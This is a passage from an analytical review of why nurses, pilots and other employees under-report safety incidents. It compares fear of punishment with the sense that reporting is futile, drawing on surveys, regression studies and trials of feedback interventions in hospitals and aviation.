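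### Recent reviews and interviews

Newer reviews do not agree on how to rank the reasons either. In *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15 studies from seven countries. They name fear of consequences and the lack of a learning, no-blame culture as the main reasons for not reporting, and say that missing feedback makes the problem worse. This is a judgment based on themes they identified with the help of an AI text-analysis tool and then checked by hand. The themes show which barriers appeared in the studies, but don't show much about how many people each one stopped. In one of the studies, a midwife told of a colleague whose report had apparently gone in the bin. An incident like that could teach staff both that reporting is pointless and that managers resent it.

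In England, Louch and colleagues list lack of time, the reporting form, a culture of blame and lack of feedback as barriers to reporting, without ranking them. One survey in their review covered 581 clinicians at 11 NHS trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals and other services. The clinicians said they lacked time, expected no action and got no feedback. Many feared repercussions, and some suspected the purpose of reports was to meet targets. A second survey asked staff at five hospitals what had happened after they reported. One third of them thought the main problem had been solved, and 60% had noticed similar incidents happening again. Their sense that reporting was futile came partly from what they had seen at work, and a more courteous reply would not have changed that.

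Clinicians interviewed for *Beyond the report* were frustrated by generic replies, such as "we are recruiting", that did not address what they had raised. Visible results and constructive feedback were strong motivators for them.

Staff talk about punishment more where they actually face it. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review, includes a survey of 251 critical care nurses at seven Iranian hospitals, where 49% had experienced an error and 71% had not reported it. The nurses worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties. They also mentioned the lack of feedback, but a nurse who could lose pay has a good reason not to report an error, whether or not anyone would respond.

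Many staff have several reasons at once for not reporting, which can be hard to see when barriers are listed separately. A nursing officer interviewed for *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026) was unsure how the reporting process worked and whether it would lead to any change, and so often did not report, "to avoid unnecessary paperwork".

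### What NHS staff answered in 2025

The largest set of answers comes from the NHS Staff Survey, in which every NHS trust in England has to take part. The NHS (2026) received 766,285 responses to the 2025 survey, from 49% of the staff it invited. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity, picked out the questions about safety:

| What staff said about their organization | Agreed |
|---|---|
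| It encourages staff to report errors, near misses and incidents | 86.2% |
| I would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% |
| It acts to stop reported errors from happening again | 67.3% |
| It gives staff feedback about changes made after reports | 61.0% |
| It treats staff involved in an error fairly | 59.3% |
| I am confident it would address a concern about unsafe practice | 55.5% |

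The 39% who did not agree that they get feedback about changes include staff who neither agreed nor disagreed, so some of them may get feedback. About 44.5% were not confident that their organization would address a concern about unsafe practice, compared with 28.9% who did not feel secure raising one. At least 15.6% of staff therefore felt secure raising a concern but were not confident that the organization would address it. A just culture has little more to offer these staff, since they already feel safe speaking up.

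Fear is still a large problem. Almost 41% could not say that their organization treats people fairly after an error, slightly more than the share who could not say that they get feedback about changes. An employee can feel secure raising a concern about someone else's practice and still dread reporting their own mistake, so the questions about raising concerns and about fair treatment may measure different fears.

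According to Patient Safety Learning, these results have hardly changed in four or five years, but they vary considerably between kinds of trust. In community trusts, which provide care outside hospitals, 75.9% of staff said their organization acts on reported errors, compared with 54.8% in ambulance trusts. Ambulance staff were also less likely to feel safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, with 45.5% not saying they felt safe, compared with 30.2% in community trusts. Perceived inaction and fear thus tend to occur in the same places, so if ambulance crews filed too few reports, a manager could not tell from these averages which of the two was responsible.

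## What pilots and other employees say

In the hospital surveys that listed missing feedback and punishment separately, staff mostly complained more about the missing feedback. In *Australian Flight Crews’ Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies* (McMurtrie and Molesworth, 2018), however, 54% of the 270 pilots asked about their past reporting lacked confidence in their employer's just culture and, as a result, had withheld some or all of their safety information. The main reason was fear of reprisal from the employer.

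In *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* (2021), the same researchers compared these pilots with 539 pilots in Europe:

| | Australian pilots | European pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted their airline's just culture | 57% | 84% |
| Had failed to report, or had under-reported, safety information | 53% | 33% |

The 57% does not match the earlier paper, in which 54% lacked confidence. The 54% may instead be the share who under-reported, which was 53% in the later paper.

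Distrust cannot explain all the missing reports. At most 16% of the European pilots did not trust their airline's just culture, yet 33% had under-reported. At least 17% of the pilots, just over half of those who had under-reported, therefore trusted it. Among the Australians, the same calculation gives at least 10%. Some of these pilots may have under-reported before they came to trust the airline. Others presumably had reasons unrelated to punishment, but the percentages do not show what those reasons were.

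European law formally recognizes just culture, which might explain the pilots' greater trust. McMurtrie and Molesworth say it is unknown whether the law makes a difference, and the airlines may differ in many other ways.

### The events pilots keep to themselves

Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, tried to measure how many events never reach an airline's safety department. They gave 86 pilots from one airline an anonymous questionnaire listing 35 types of event. For each type, the pilots wrote down how many they had experienced in the past twelve months and how many they had reported, which gives

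unreported share = 1 − (reports ÷ events)

Pilots disagreed wildly about small matters that the crew had fully dealt with. Some recalled up to 1,000 departures from standard procedure in the year and others none. The figures below therefore include only events that the crew did not fully contain:

| Type of event | Events recalled | Unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure caused by poor organization, such as rushed ground handling | 376 | 93.9% |
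| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96.2% |
| Landing from an approach that was not stable | 32 | 96.9% |
| Wrong take-off data or performance calculation | 25 | 100% |
| Unruly passengers | 24 | 16.7% |
| Smell on the flight deck | 15 | 40.0% |
| Flying too close to another aircraft | 12 | 25.0% |

Pilots reported most problems caused by passengers or other aircraft, but almost none of their own slips or the tiredness and hurry that the airline could have done something about. The safety department would have received about 13 reports for 338 events involving fatigue, illness or stress, compared with nine reports for 12 events in which aircraft flew too close to each other. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that an airline relying on such reports could underestimate the danger of fatigue and overestimate technical risks.

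Short-haul and long-haul pilots ranked their reasons for not reporting differently, although each ranking comes from only about 35 people. Short-haul pilots ranked complicated reporting software first, then negative feedback from superiors, then their inability to bring about change. Long-haul pilots ranked negative feedback first, then their inability to bring about change and a general feeling that reports were meaningless, both of which are forms of futility. Negative feedback presumably means an unfriendly reaction from a manager, which is closer to punishment than to silence.

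When asked how their reporting had changed over ten years, 47% of the pilots said they wrote fewer reports and 3% said they wrote more. Reporting fatigue would cause a decline like this, but so would awkward software. Haslbeck and colleagues did not show whether the pilots who wrote fewer reports were the same ones who thought reports were pointless.

### Interviews with British pilots

*Investigating Reporting Culture Amongst Pilots* (Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, 2015) gives pilots' own explanations in more detail. Researchers at the London School of Economics interviewed 39 pilots for the study, which was commissioned by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the pilots' union, BALPA. Most of the pilots had volunteered in response to an email sent to more than 10,000 license holders. The group was skewed towards experienced British Airways pilots, and 28 of the 39 were captains.

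All the pilots had filed safety reports, but most did not know what had happened to the reports. They often heard nothing more unless the airline had further questions. A few were too busy to mind, but most would have liked an update. Senior pilots could sometimes call the safety department and ask.

The regulator gave these pilots no feedback either. It told the researchers that it contacted people who filed reports only when an investigation required it, mainly because it lacked time. Pilots could once follow their reports on a web page, but the regulator had restricted access for security reasons.

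Several pilots doubted that anybody used the reports. Some described something very like reporting fatigue, in which a keen colleague files report after report, sees nothing change and gradually becomes discouraged. These accounts were mostly about how pilots in general behave, so they show that pilots expect inaction to have this effect, but not how often it does.

Fear of reporting depended heavily on a pilot's position. Most pilots, including those at the major airlines, were confident that they could report a mistake without punishment. The anxious ones were new pilots without secure contracts, and first officers at airlines that did not promote by seniority. They feared that a reputation for causing trouble could keep them from getting a promotion or a job at another airline. Many new pilots had also spent heavily on their own training. Reporting fatigue seemed especially risky, because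 a manager might conclude that the pilot was unsuited to the work. Some captains said they would hesitate to insist on a report that might harm a first officer's career.

Pilots also filed reports out of fear. Electronic monitoring detects departures from the prescribed speed or height, and pilots reported these even when they saw no danger, because managers would otherwise ask why they had not. Some junior pilots worried more about failing to report an event than about reporting it.

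Many pilots also believed that airlines did not want to hear about dangers from commercial pressure, such as heavy rosters, short turnarounds and minimum fuel. They considered some of these among the biggest risks in flying, but thought them unlikely to prompt a standard safety report. This may help explain why Haslbeck and colleagues found so few reports of fatigue.

### An unresponsive regulator and the opinion of practitioners

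In 2018, the General Aviation Advocacy Network surveyed hundreds of pilots and engineers about New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. Newshub's *Pilots frustrated by Civil Aviation Authority's inaction on safety complaints* describes one case in which two aircraft had to turn away from each other over the Rimutakas, where pilots had no common radio frequency. The authority learned of the near miss but sent no feedback. Another 26 respondents had raised safety concerns and got no response.

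The network is a campaigning group, and the authority called much of its material unbalanced, misleading or wrong. But the authority conceded that the near miss deserved feedback, even though it fell below the threshold for an investigation, and that failures to give feedback had "not been uncommon". The survey is good evidence that people heard nothing back, but it does not show whether they stopped complaining afterwards.

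People who run or advise reporting systems are confident that employees stop reporting when they see no response. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026), a Flight Safety Foundation article, collects opinions from several of them, who offered almost no data. Antonio Cortés, a human factors consultant, thinks the belief that a report will lead to meaningful action often matters more than trust in a just culture. He also warns airlines against encouraging reports before they can handle them. Jurgita Baleviciene, head of safety at the airline Avion Express, puts trust in the organization and its investigators first. Her airline tells each reporter what it did, and 70 to 75% of its safety reports are voluntary, but there is no comparison to show how much the replies contribute to that share.

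John Goglia, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues that several people usually know about the same hazard, so if one of them reports it and the others see no response, they will stop reporting too, whatever confidentiality the airline promises. Morrison and Milliken also thought that employees pick up such beliefs second-hand. This can happen only if the others know that someone filed a report, and Goglia gives no figures. He describes a major airline where a first-line manager has to give some answer by the end of the shift, even if it is only that the safety committee now has the matter.

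Cortés thinks fear spreads in the same way. If colleagues believe that someone was disciplined for reporting, they hold back their own reports, even if the discipline was for something else.

### Employees in other kinds of work

Studies of employees in general also differ on which reason is more common. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* quotes figures from a *Harvard Business Review* article by Detert, Burris and Harrison. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. In a separate study of a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Suggesting improvements is less risky than reporting errors, so these figures probably overstate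 how much more common futility would be than fear in safety reporting.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their worries about speaking up were:

| What they expected | Share of the 40 |
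|---|---|
| A bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damaged relationships | 27.5% |
| No effect | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% |

Ten people mentioned futility and nine mentioned retaliation. Fear is more common than futility only if it includes fear of bad labels and damaged relationships. Milliken and colleagues argue that it should, because people with a bad name at work lose the cooperation they need to do their jobs, and then their careers suffer. The anxious British pilots reasoned similarly about their reputations. A just culture policy that rules out formal discipline does little to prevent these harms.

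The interviews also give Goglia's claim some support. Employees said they had learned to keep quiet partly by watching others. One woman at a financial firm knew that her boss had brushed off a colleague who raised the same issue. She concluded that speaking up would be futile and feared that she "would only lose out in terms of being seen negatively".

### What US federal employees say

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the federal civil service from abuses such as retaliation, has surveyed far more people. It asks mainly about waste and illegal conduct. Reporting these would often have meant accusing someone, so one might expect fear to be the main reason for not reporting.

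Even so, futility was the main reason employees gave for not reporting. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, cites a 1983 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board in which 69% of employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. The most common reason, which 53% gave, was that nothing would be done. Nine years later the Board surveyed more than 13,000 employees for *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993). Half of those who had seen something wrong had reported it. Of those who had not, 59% thought nothing would be done and 33% feared retaliation. Only 10% thought nothing could be done, so most of those who expected no action blamed the people who would receive the report.

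Fear may have been more common than 33%, because employees could choose several reasons. Reporting was too great a risk according to 28%, and 20% feared that someone would disclose their identity. Depending on how much these groups overlapped, between 33% and 81% had at least one of the three fears. Futility was the most common single reason, but the published figures don't show whether it was more common than all kinds of fear combined.

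Whether people reported a problem depended heavily on what they had seen. Of the employees who had observed a danger to public health or safety, 78% reported it, compared with 37% of those who had seen somebody steal federal property. This fits the prediction that people who doubt that reporting helps will keep reporting serious problems after they stop reporting lesser ones, although the Board did not ask whether employees had stopped reporting anything.

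The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports a 2010 survey that asked more than 40,000 employees what would affect their decision whether to report wrongdoing if they saw it tomorrow. Lack of proof would matter to 74%, the largest share. The belief that nothing would be done to stop the wrongdoing would matter to 54%, the prospect of suspension, demotion or dismissal to 37%, and other retaliation to 39%. The question was hypothetical, and people may be less brave at work than they imagine.

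According to Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023), perceived retaliation against whistleblowers rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016 and then fell to 6.5% in 2021, so a ranking from one year may not hold in another.

### When fear comes first

Job security has the clearest connection with fear of reporting. In the British interviews, the pilots who worried about their careers were mainly those without secure contracts or promotion by seniority, while captains and pilots on permanent contracts were more confident. Doubts about whether anybody used the reports were widespread in both groups. If a secure job reduces the fear but not the doubts, futility should be the main reason permanent staff give for not reporting, as it was in the 1992 federal survey. The evidence is thin, because only 11 of the British pilots were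 first officers and the federal survey had no temporary staff for comparison. Haslbeck and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is worse at low-cost airlines, which often hire pilots through agencies, but they did not test this.

Employees on insecure contracts may also feel least able to change anything. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. Powerless employees have reason to expect that they will be punished for speaking up and that their reports will be ignored, so an insecure contract could strengthen both beliefs.

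Legal protection has a weaker connection to reporting. Among federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, the share who reported it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, and Congress strengthened whistleblower protections in 1989. But the share of reporters who said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal also rose, from 24% to 37%, so reporting had not become safer. Only a third of the 1992 witnesses had at least some knowledge of what they could do if someone retaliated. Those who believed their rights would help them were no more likely to report unless they also knew those rights well. As with the South Australian doctors and their statutory immunity, legal protection probably has little effect on people who barely know about it.

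The type of event also matters, although the surveys differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. Federal employees most often saw waste from badly managed programs, which managers may well have known about already, and their main reason for staying silent was that they thought reporting would be futile. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees most often kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss, and they worried most about what people would think of them. A report about fatigue or a punishing roster raises both problems, because it criticizes a decision that managers made for commercial reasons. A first officer on a temporary contract may expect such a report to harm their career and change nothing, and then neither a promise of protection nor a prompt reply would be enough alone.

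## Which workplaces report more: statistical associations with feedback and fear

Nurses and pilots can say why they did not file a report, but they may be wrong about their own reasons. Researchers can instead ask staff how their workplace handles errors, ask separately how often people there report them, and check which answers are correlated. If missing feedback discourages reporting, staff who hear back should describe more reporting than staff who don't, and if fear of punishment discourages it, staff who expect blame should describe less than staff who don't.

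Nearly all of this research uses the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a questionnaire that AHRQ released in 2004. Its 42 main questions form 12 scales, and a person's score on each scale is the average of three or four answers, from 1 to 5. Three of the scales matter here:

| Scale | What staff rate |
|---|---|
| Feedback about error | Whether they hear about changes made after event reports, whether they hear about errors in their unit, and whether the unit discusses how to prevent a repeat |
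| Non-punitive response to error | Whether "staff feel like their mistakes are held against them", whether a report seems to target the person instead of the problem, and whether staff worry about their personnel files |
| Frequency of events reported | How often staff report a mistake that someone caught in time, one that could not have harmed the patient, and one that could have but did not |

Researchers reverse the scores on the blame questions, so a high score means staff expect little punishment. In a separate question, respondents give the number of reports they have filed in the past 12 months.

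The frequency scale leaves out errors that harmed a patient, which are the most likely to bring punishment, so it may miss some of the effect of fear. It is better for studying futility, because the decision model predicts that people who get no response stop reporting minor events first.

### How large the association is

Jonathan Burlison and colleagues at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis analyzed answers from 223,412 staff in 7,816 units of 967 US hospitals, collected between 2008 and 2011. They considered ten features of safety culture, both within each unit and across each hospital. Feedback about error explained the most variation in reporting frequency that the other features could not account for. This held for all three kinds of mistake, according to St. Jude's *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report errors* (2016). Staff also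 described more reporting where they believed the hospital would improve its systems instead of blaming individuals. Richter, McAlearney and Pennell (2015), in *Evaluating the effect of safety culture on error reporting*, likewise found feedback and organizational learning among the strongest predictors of reporting in the US data.

Unlike a ranking, a coefficient shows how much a feature matters. It is the predicted difference in one score when another score is a point higher and everything else in the analysis stays the same. *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* (El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues, 2011) reports a coefficient of 0.366 for feedback, based on a survey of 6,807 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals. If two nurses at similar hospitals gave the same answers about teamwork, staffing, blame and so on, but one scored feedback at 3 and the other at 4, the second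 would be expected to score reporting frequency about a third of a point higher, or a third of the way from "sometimes" to "most of the time".

The coefficient for non-punitive response was 0.040. A four-point difference, from the worst possible score to the best, would therefore be associated with 1.46 points more reporting for feedback and 0.16 points more for non-punitive response.

Two smaller studies used the same questionnaire. Alswat, Abdalla and colleagues (2017), in *Improving patient safety culture in Saudi Arabia (2012–2015)*, had answers from 2,592 staff of a teaching hospital in Riyadh, most of them nurses. Silverglow, Wijk and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety culture in home care settings in Sweden*, surveyed 66 people who care for older patients at home. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise each estimate is:

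| Study | Feedback about error | Non-punitive response |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 0.366 (0.32 to 0.41) | 0.040 (0.00 to 0.08) |
| Riyadh | 0.431 (0.34 to 0.52) | −0.061 (−0.14 to 0.02) |
| Swedish home care | 0.58 (0.20 to 0.97) | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.26) |

In all three, better feedback went with more reporting, while the estimates for non-punitive response were too close to zero to establish any association. The Swedish figures are weak evidence because only 51 people answered fully enough to be included in an analysis with 13 explanatory variables, and Silverglow and colleagues give the feedback coefficient as 0.58 in one place and 0.49 in another. *Patient safety culture in Palestine* also found that nurses at university hospitals described more reporting where they saw more feedback, with a coefficient of 0.334.

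Feedback does not explain most of the differences in how often people report. Gampetro, Segvich and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between safety outcomes and communication practices among pediatric nurses*, found almost the same coefficient for feedback among US children's nurses in two rounds of the survey, 0.432 in 2016 and 0.436 in 2018. Feedback and open communication together explained 23% of the variation in reporting frequency in the first round and 20% in the second.

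Denny's doctoral dissertation, *Medical Error Reporting and Patient Safety* (2017), allows a more direct comparison of feedback with fear. Denny used answers from 384,997 staff at 612 US hospitals and combined 20 of the questions into five uncorrelated factors, so the share of variation each factor explains is the square of its standardized coefficient. Communication and feedback explained the most, about 17% (0.416²), followed by support from hospital management at about 6%. The absence of fear of retribution explained about 1% (0.105²).

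But two of the five questions in Denny's feedback factor ask whether staff speak up freely and feel able to question people with more authority. Both have as much to do with fear as with feedback, so feedback probably explains less than the 17% and fear more than the 1%.

### Reports people say they filed

All these figures measure how often staff think people in their unit report mistakes. The association with feedback almost disappeared when researchers looked at the number of reports respondents said they had filed themselves.

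Denny's five factors explained 27.4% of the variation in self-rated frequency but only 1.7% of the variation in the number of reports. The coefficient for feedback was 0.416 for self-rated frequency. For the number of reports, it was −0.029, so staff who saw more feedback had filed very slightly fewer reports, and the coefficient for the absence of fear was 0.033. These last two coefficients are statistically significant in a sample of this size but too small to matter.

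Lebanese staff who rated feedback one point higher had 1.17 times the odds of being in a higher category for the number of reports filed. About 41% of staff had filed at least one report in the past year, and that difference in odds would raise the share to about 45%. Staff who rated non-punitive response one point higher had 1.10 times the odds, which would raise it to about 44%. The number of reports filed was therefore only slightly more strongly associated with feedback than with fear, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the two estimates.

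In Riyadh, feedback had no association with reporting (odds ratio 0.99). Staff who expected less blame had filed fewer reports (odds ratio 0.83), the opposite of what one would expect if fear kept people from reporting. Possibly staff who file reports are the ones who find out how managers treat people who report.

The number of reports filed reflects something the respondent did, but it also depends on how much goes wrong and how much of it the person sees. In Lebanon, 26% of pharmacists had filed more than five reports, compared with 6% of nurses, presumably because checking other people's prescriptions is part of a pharmacist's job. Staff who thought their hospital handled patient transfers and shift changes well had filed fewer reports. In Riyadh, staff who thought their unit had enough people had also filed fewer. Well-run units probably have fewer events to report. If a hospital gives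 good feedback and also fixes hazards, its staff could become more willing to report without filing more reports.

The self-rated frequency has a different weakness, because staff may overestimate how often their colleagues report. In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City*, a survey of nurses in Jeddah, most nurses said that mistakes were reported most of the time or always, yet 44% had not filed any reports in a year. Both can be true if few of them came across a mistake. But El-Jardali and colleagues found that quality and safety officers, who are in the best position to know how many reports arrive, rated reporting frequency 3.49 on average, compared with 3.89 among nurses. Perhaps staff who hear a lot about errors get the impression that everyone reports them.

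Feedback is clearly associated with the belief that colleagues report, but at most weakly associated with the number of reports people remember filing. None of these studies counted the reports in the hospital's own system.

### Reasons the association could mislead

The same person rates feedback and reporting in one sitting. A nurse who likes the hospital may give it high marks for everything, which would create an association even if feedback had no effect on reporting. El-Jardali and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tried to limit it by keeping answers anonymous and varying the order of the questions. Goodwill cannot fully explain the association, though, because it should raise every scale about equally, and in Lebanon the correlation with reporting frequency was 0.378 for feedback, 0.243 for management support and 0.116 for non-punitive response.

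The questionnaire's layout could inflate the association between feedback and reporting in particular. In the US version, the feedback questions come in the section just before the ones on reporting frequency, and both use answers from "never" to "always". The blame questions appear earlier, ask for agreement or disagreement, and are all worded negatively. People who tend to tick the right-hand side of the page would therefore make feedback and reporting look related, and would weaken any association with blame. The open communication questions are in the same section as the feedback questions and use the same answers, so the layout should affect them in the same way. Their coefficient was only 0.044 in Lebanon and −0.004 in Riyadh, so layout does not explain why feedback is so strongly associated with reporting.

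The wording of the feedback questions is a more serious problem. One asks whether staff hear about changes made on the basis of event reports, and on a ward where nobody files reports the only accurate answer is "never". Another asks whether staff hear about errors in their unit, which is unlikely if nobody mentions them. A low feedback score can therefore result from low reporting, so the scale partly measures what it is supposed to predict.

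Wards that report more may get more feedback simply because they file more reports. Suppose a hospital replies to one report in ten on every ward. A ward that files 200 reports a year would get 20 replies, and a ward that files 20 would get two. Staff on the first ward would say that they often hear back and that people often report. An analyst would then find a strong association between feedback and reporting, even if the replies had changed nobody's behavior.

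The analyses also compare individuals more than workplaces. Denny, for example, treated each respondent as a separate case. Two nurses on the same ward get the same newsletter and attend the same meetings, but perhaps only one notices the feedback. Someone who cares about safety could easily read more of the feedback and report more, whatever the hospital does.

A single survey cannot show reporting fatigue, because it cannot show a decline in reporting. Alswat and colleagues come nearest, because they surveyed the same hospital in 2012 and 2015. Between the two surveys, the average feedback score rose by 0.38 points and reporting frequency by 0.40, while non-punitive response rose by only 0.08. This fits the idea that feedback encourages reporting even when staff still expect blame. But the other nine scales also rose, and the coefficient of 0.431 predicts that the better feedback would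 raise reporting by only about 0.16 points, less than half the actual increase.

Researchers' advice often goes further than these data support. James Hoffman, the senior researcher on the St. Jude study, suggested that increasing reports "may be as simple as" thanking staff who file them and telling them what the hospital is doing in response. He may be right, but the study did not compare hospitals before and after they started doing this. Gampetro and colleagues state that their study cannot show causes, yet they treat low numbers of reports as a warning that nurses do not feel safe to report, even though their analysis left out the questions about punishment.

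### Speaking up and holding back

Sherf and colleagues' pooled results linked speaking up mainly to perceived impact and holding back mainly to psychological safety. They offer an explanation for why fear predicts reporting so weakly in the hospital surveys, drawing on the theory that people have one motivational system for pursuing goals and another for avoiding threats. As UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains, people speak up to bring about change, so they look for signs that it will make a difference, and they hold back to avoid harm, so they look for signs of danger.

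The hospital questionnaire measures how often staff speak up by reporting mistakes, but not how often they keep mistakes to themselves. If Sherf and colleagues are right, feedback should be more strongly associated than fear with speaking up, though fear might well have the stronger association with keeping mistakes quiet. The survey results may therefore reflect AHRQ's choice of question as much as the reasons reports go missing.

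Some evidence does link fear to reporting. *Nurses' willingness to report near misses*, a survey of 489 nurses on 34 wards of a Korean university hospital, found that nurses were less willing to report near misses if they showed more defensive silence, meaning staying quiet out of fear. Nurses with unclear roles were also less willing, while those with a trusting relationship with their manager were more willing. The study was not designed to compare fear with missing feedback, so it does not contradict the other surveys.

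Sherf and colleagues also followed employees over time, which the hospital studies did not do. In a six-month panel study with questionnaires at set intervals, they found the same pattern as in the pooled studies. They also tested for reverse causality, the possibility that speaking up makes people feel influential. This is better evidence about the direction of causality than a single survey can provide. But it still concerns ideas and concerns at work in general, and people's beliefs about their influence, which a reply to a safety report may or may not change. Silence was also more strongly associated with burnout than speaking up was, so exhausted staff may be holding back more than the number of reports indicates.

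Morrison, See and Pan attributed silence partly to powerlessness, based on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern, feeling powerless had less effect on people who saw their supervisor as open to input. The experiment makes it more plausible that powerlessness causes silence, because researchers can control conditions in a laboratory more closely than on a ward. A hospital cannot give every junior nurse more power, but it can influence how supervisors respond.

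Openness to input could reduce both fear and the sense that reporting is futile, since a supervisor who answers a report shows that someone read it and that nobody is angry. A prompt reply might then encourage reporting partly by making staff feel safer. The hospital regressions compare people who expect the same amount of blame, so they would leave out that part of the benefit, but it would be small because the coefficients for blame are so close to zero.

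## Trials that gave reporters a reply

The hospital surveys could not show whether feedback makes people report or whether keen reporters notice more feedback. Researchers can separate these explanations with a trial in which they reply to some people but not others, then count who reports again. If they assign people to the two groups at random, keen reporters should be equally common in both, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the replies.

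Hospitals have hardly ever done this. The best trials come from city services, where residents reported uncollected rubbish and broken sidewalks.

### A package in South Australia

After asking staff in six South Australian hospitals what kept them from reporting, Evans and colleagues tried to remove several of the obstacles at once. Their trial, *Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007), compared 10 hospital units that received a package of changes with 10 that did not. Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals*, list what the package contained:

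- a manual on which events to report, and teaching sessions during ordinary departmental meetings
- a form of one page instead of three
- a free telephone line on which staff could report to a registered nurse at any hour
- newsletters and emails that summarized recent reports and the improvements that followed

The rates below are reports per 10,000 days of occupied beds, which allows for units of different sizes:

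| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with the package | 82.8 | 189.6 | 106.8 (129%) |
| Comparison units | 54.5 | 101.0 | 46.5 (85%) |

Reporting more than doubled in the units with the package, but it also nearly doubled in the units without it. Staff there may have heard about the training from colleagues, or reporting may have been getting more attention everywhere.

The estimate of the package's effect depends on how much reporting would have grown without it. If the package units would have gained as many reports as the comparison units, the package added 60.3 reports per 10,000 bed days. If they would have grown by the same percentage, they would have reached about 153 reports per 10,000 bed days without the package, which raised reporting about 24% above that level. Neither estimate is secure, because Evans and colleagues did not assign the units randomly and the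 package units started with 52% more reports than the others. Gleeson and colleagues rated the trial lower because of this initial difference.

The trial also cannot show what the feedback contributed. In the decision model, a shorter form reduces the effort of reporting, while news of improvements raises the expected chance of a response. The manual has a third effect, teaching staff to recognize more events as reportable. The telephone line probably had the first two effects, since calling is quicker than writing and somebody answers. The 24% could have come almost entirely from the shorter form or almost entirely from the newsletters, and the totals would look the same. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to give some units only the new form, some only the feedback, some both and some neither.

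The feedback that Gleeson and colleagues describe was also general news for all staff, not a reply to the person who filed the report.

### Seventeen studies and almost no comparison groups

Gleeson and colleagues searched for all studies of hospitals that had tried to increase reports of medication errors. They found 17, and reporting rose in all of them. Fifteen compared a hospital or department before and after the change, one surveyed 550 US hospitals that had adopted an online system, and only the South Australian trial had a comparison group.

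Reporting rose sharply in some studies. The anesthesia department of a US children's hospital went from 1.33 near-miss reports a month to 50 after it introduced an online system and began sending staff regular summaries. A British psychiatric hospital went from 1.4 reports a month to 18.6. But 13 of the 17 studies involved a new reporting system, and a hospital that receives one or two reports a month will almost certainly get more when it launches one. The 10 South Australian comparison units improved by 85% without receiving the package, so gains in a before-and-after study without a comparison group may not come from the intervention.

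Reporting also rose severalfold where Gleeson and colleagues list no feedback. One US university hospital went from 19 reports a month to 102 with a new paper form, a large teaching campaign, and certificates for the unit that reported most. Another went from 6.7 to 37.3 with an online system alone. A large initial rise therefore does not require feedback. Feedback could still affect whether staff keep reporting after the novelty wears off, but before-and-after averages cannot show whether it does. No study tested feedback by itself, because the five that Gleeson and colleagues classed as making a single change had all introduced a reporting system.

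The Cochrane review *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* used stricter criteria. It accepted randomized trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and interrupted time series, which measure reporting many times before and after a change to see whether the trend shifts. Only four studies qualified, none of them randomized. The one with a comparison group, probably the South Australian trial, found a significant improvement. Of the three time series, one found an improvement from nine months onwards, and the other two found no statistically significant improvement. The reviewers concluded that nobody could draw lessons for clinical practice from these studies.

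Newer hospital studies often still compare a hospital with itself before and after a change. In *Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model*, which applies a systematic problem-solving method to reporting, researchers surveyed staff in May 2021 and again in the first two weeks of February 2022, just as the period after the changes began. The second survey was too early to show whether staff tire of the new arrangements.

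### The first randomized hospital trial

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve hospital incident reporting and its first tests. The team, at a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles, was running a randomized trial of the method and knew of no earlier randomized trial of any way to improve such reporting. Nurses on a ward help choose one kind of medication problem and learn to write more informative reports. For a few months, the team prompts them to report that problem. Investigators then look into its causes, the ward's leaders decide on a remedy, and every nurse on the ward gets a written account of the causes and the remedy.

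In a seven-week test on two wards in 2019, reports rose from an average of four a week to 10, and the share that were near misses rose from about 6% to 47%. In a longer test on one ward in 2022, nurses filed 41 medication reports in six months, down from 48 in the previous six. Reports about the automated drug dispensing machine fell from 18 to eight, even though the nurses had chosen errors at the machine as the problem to work on.

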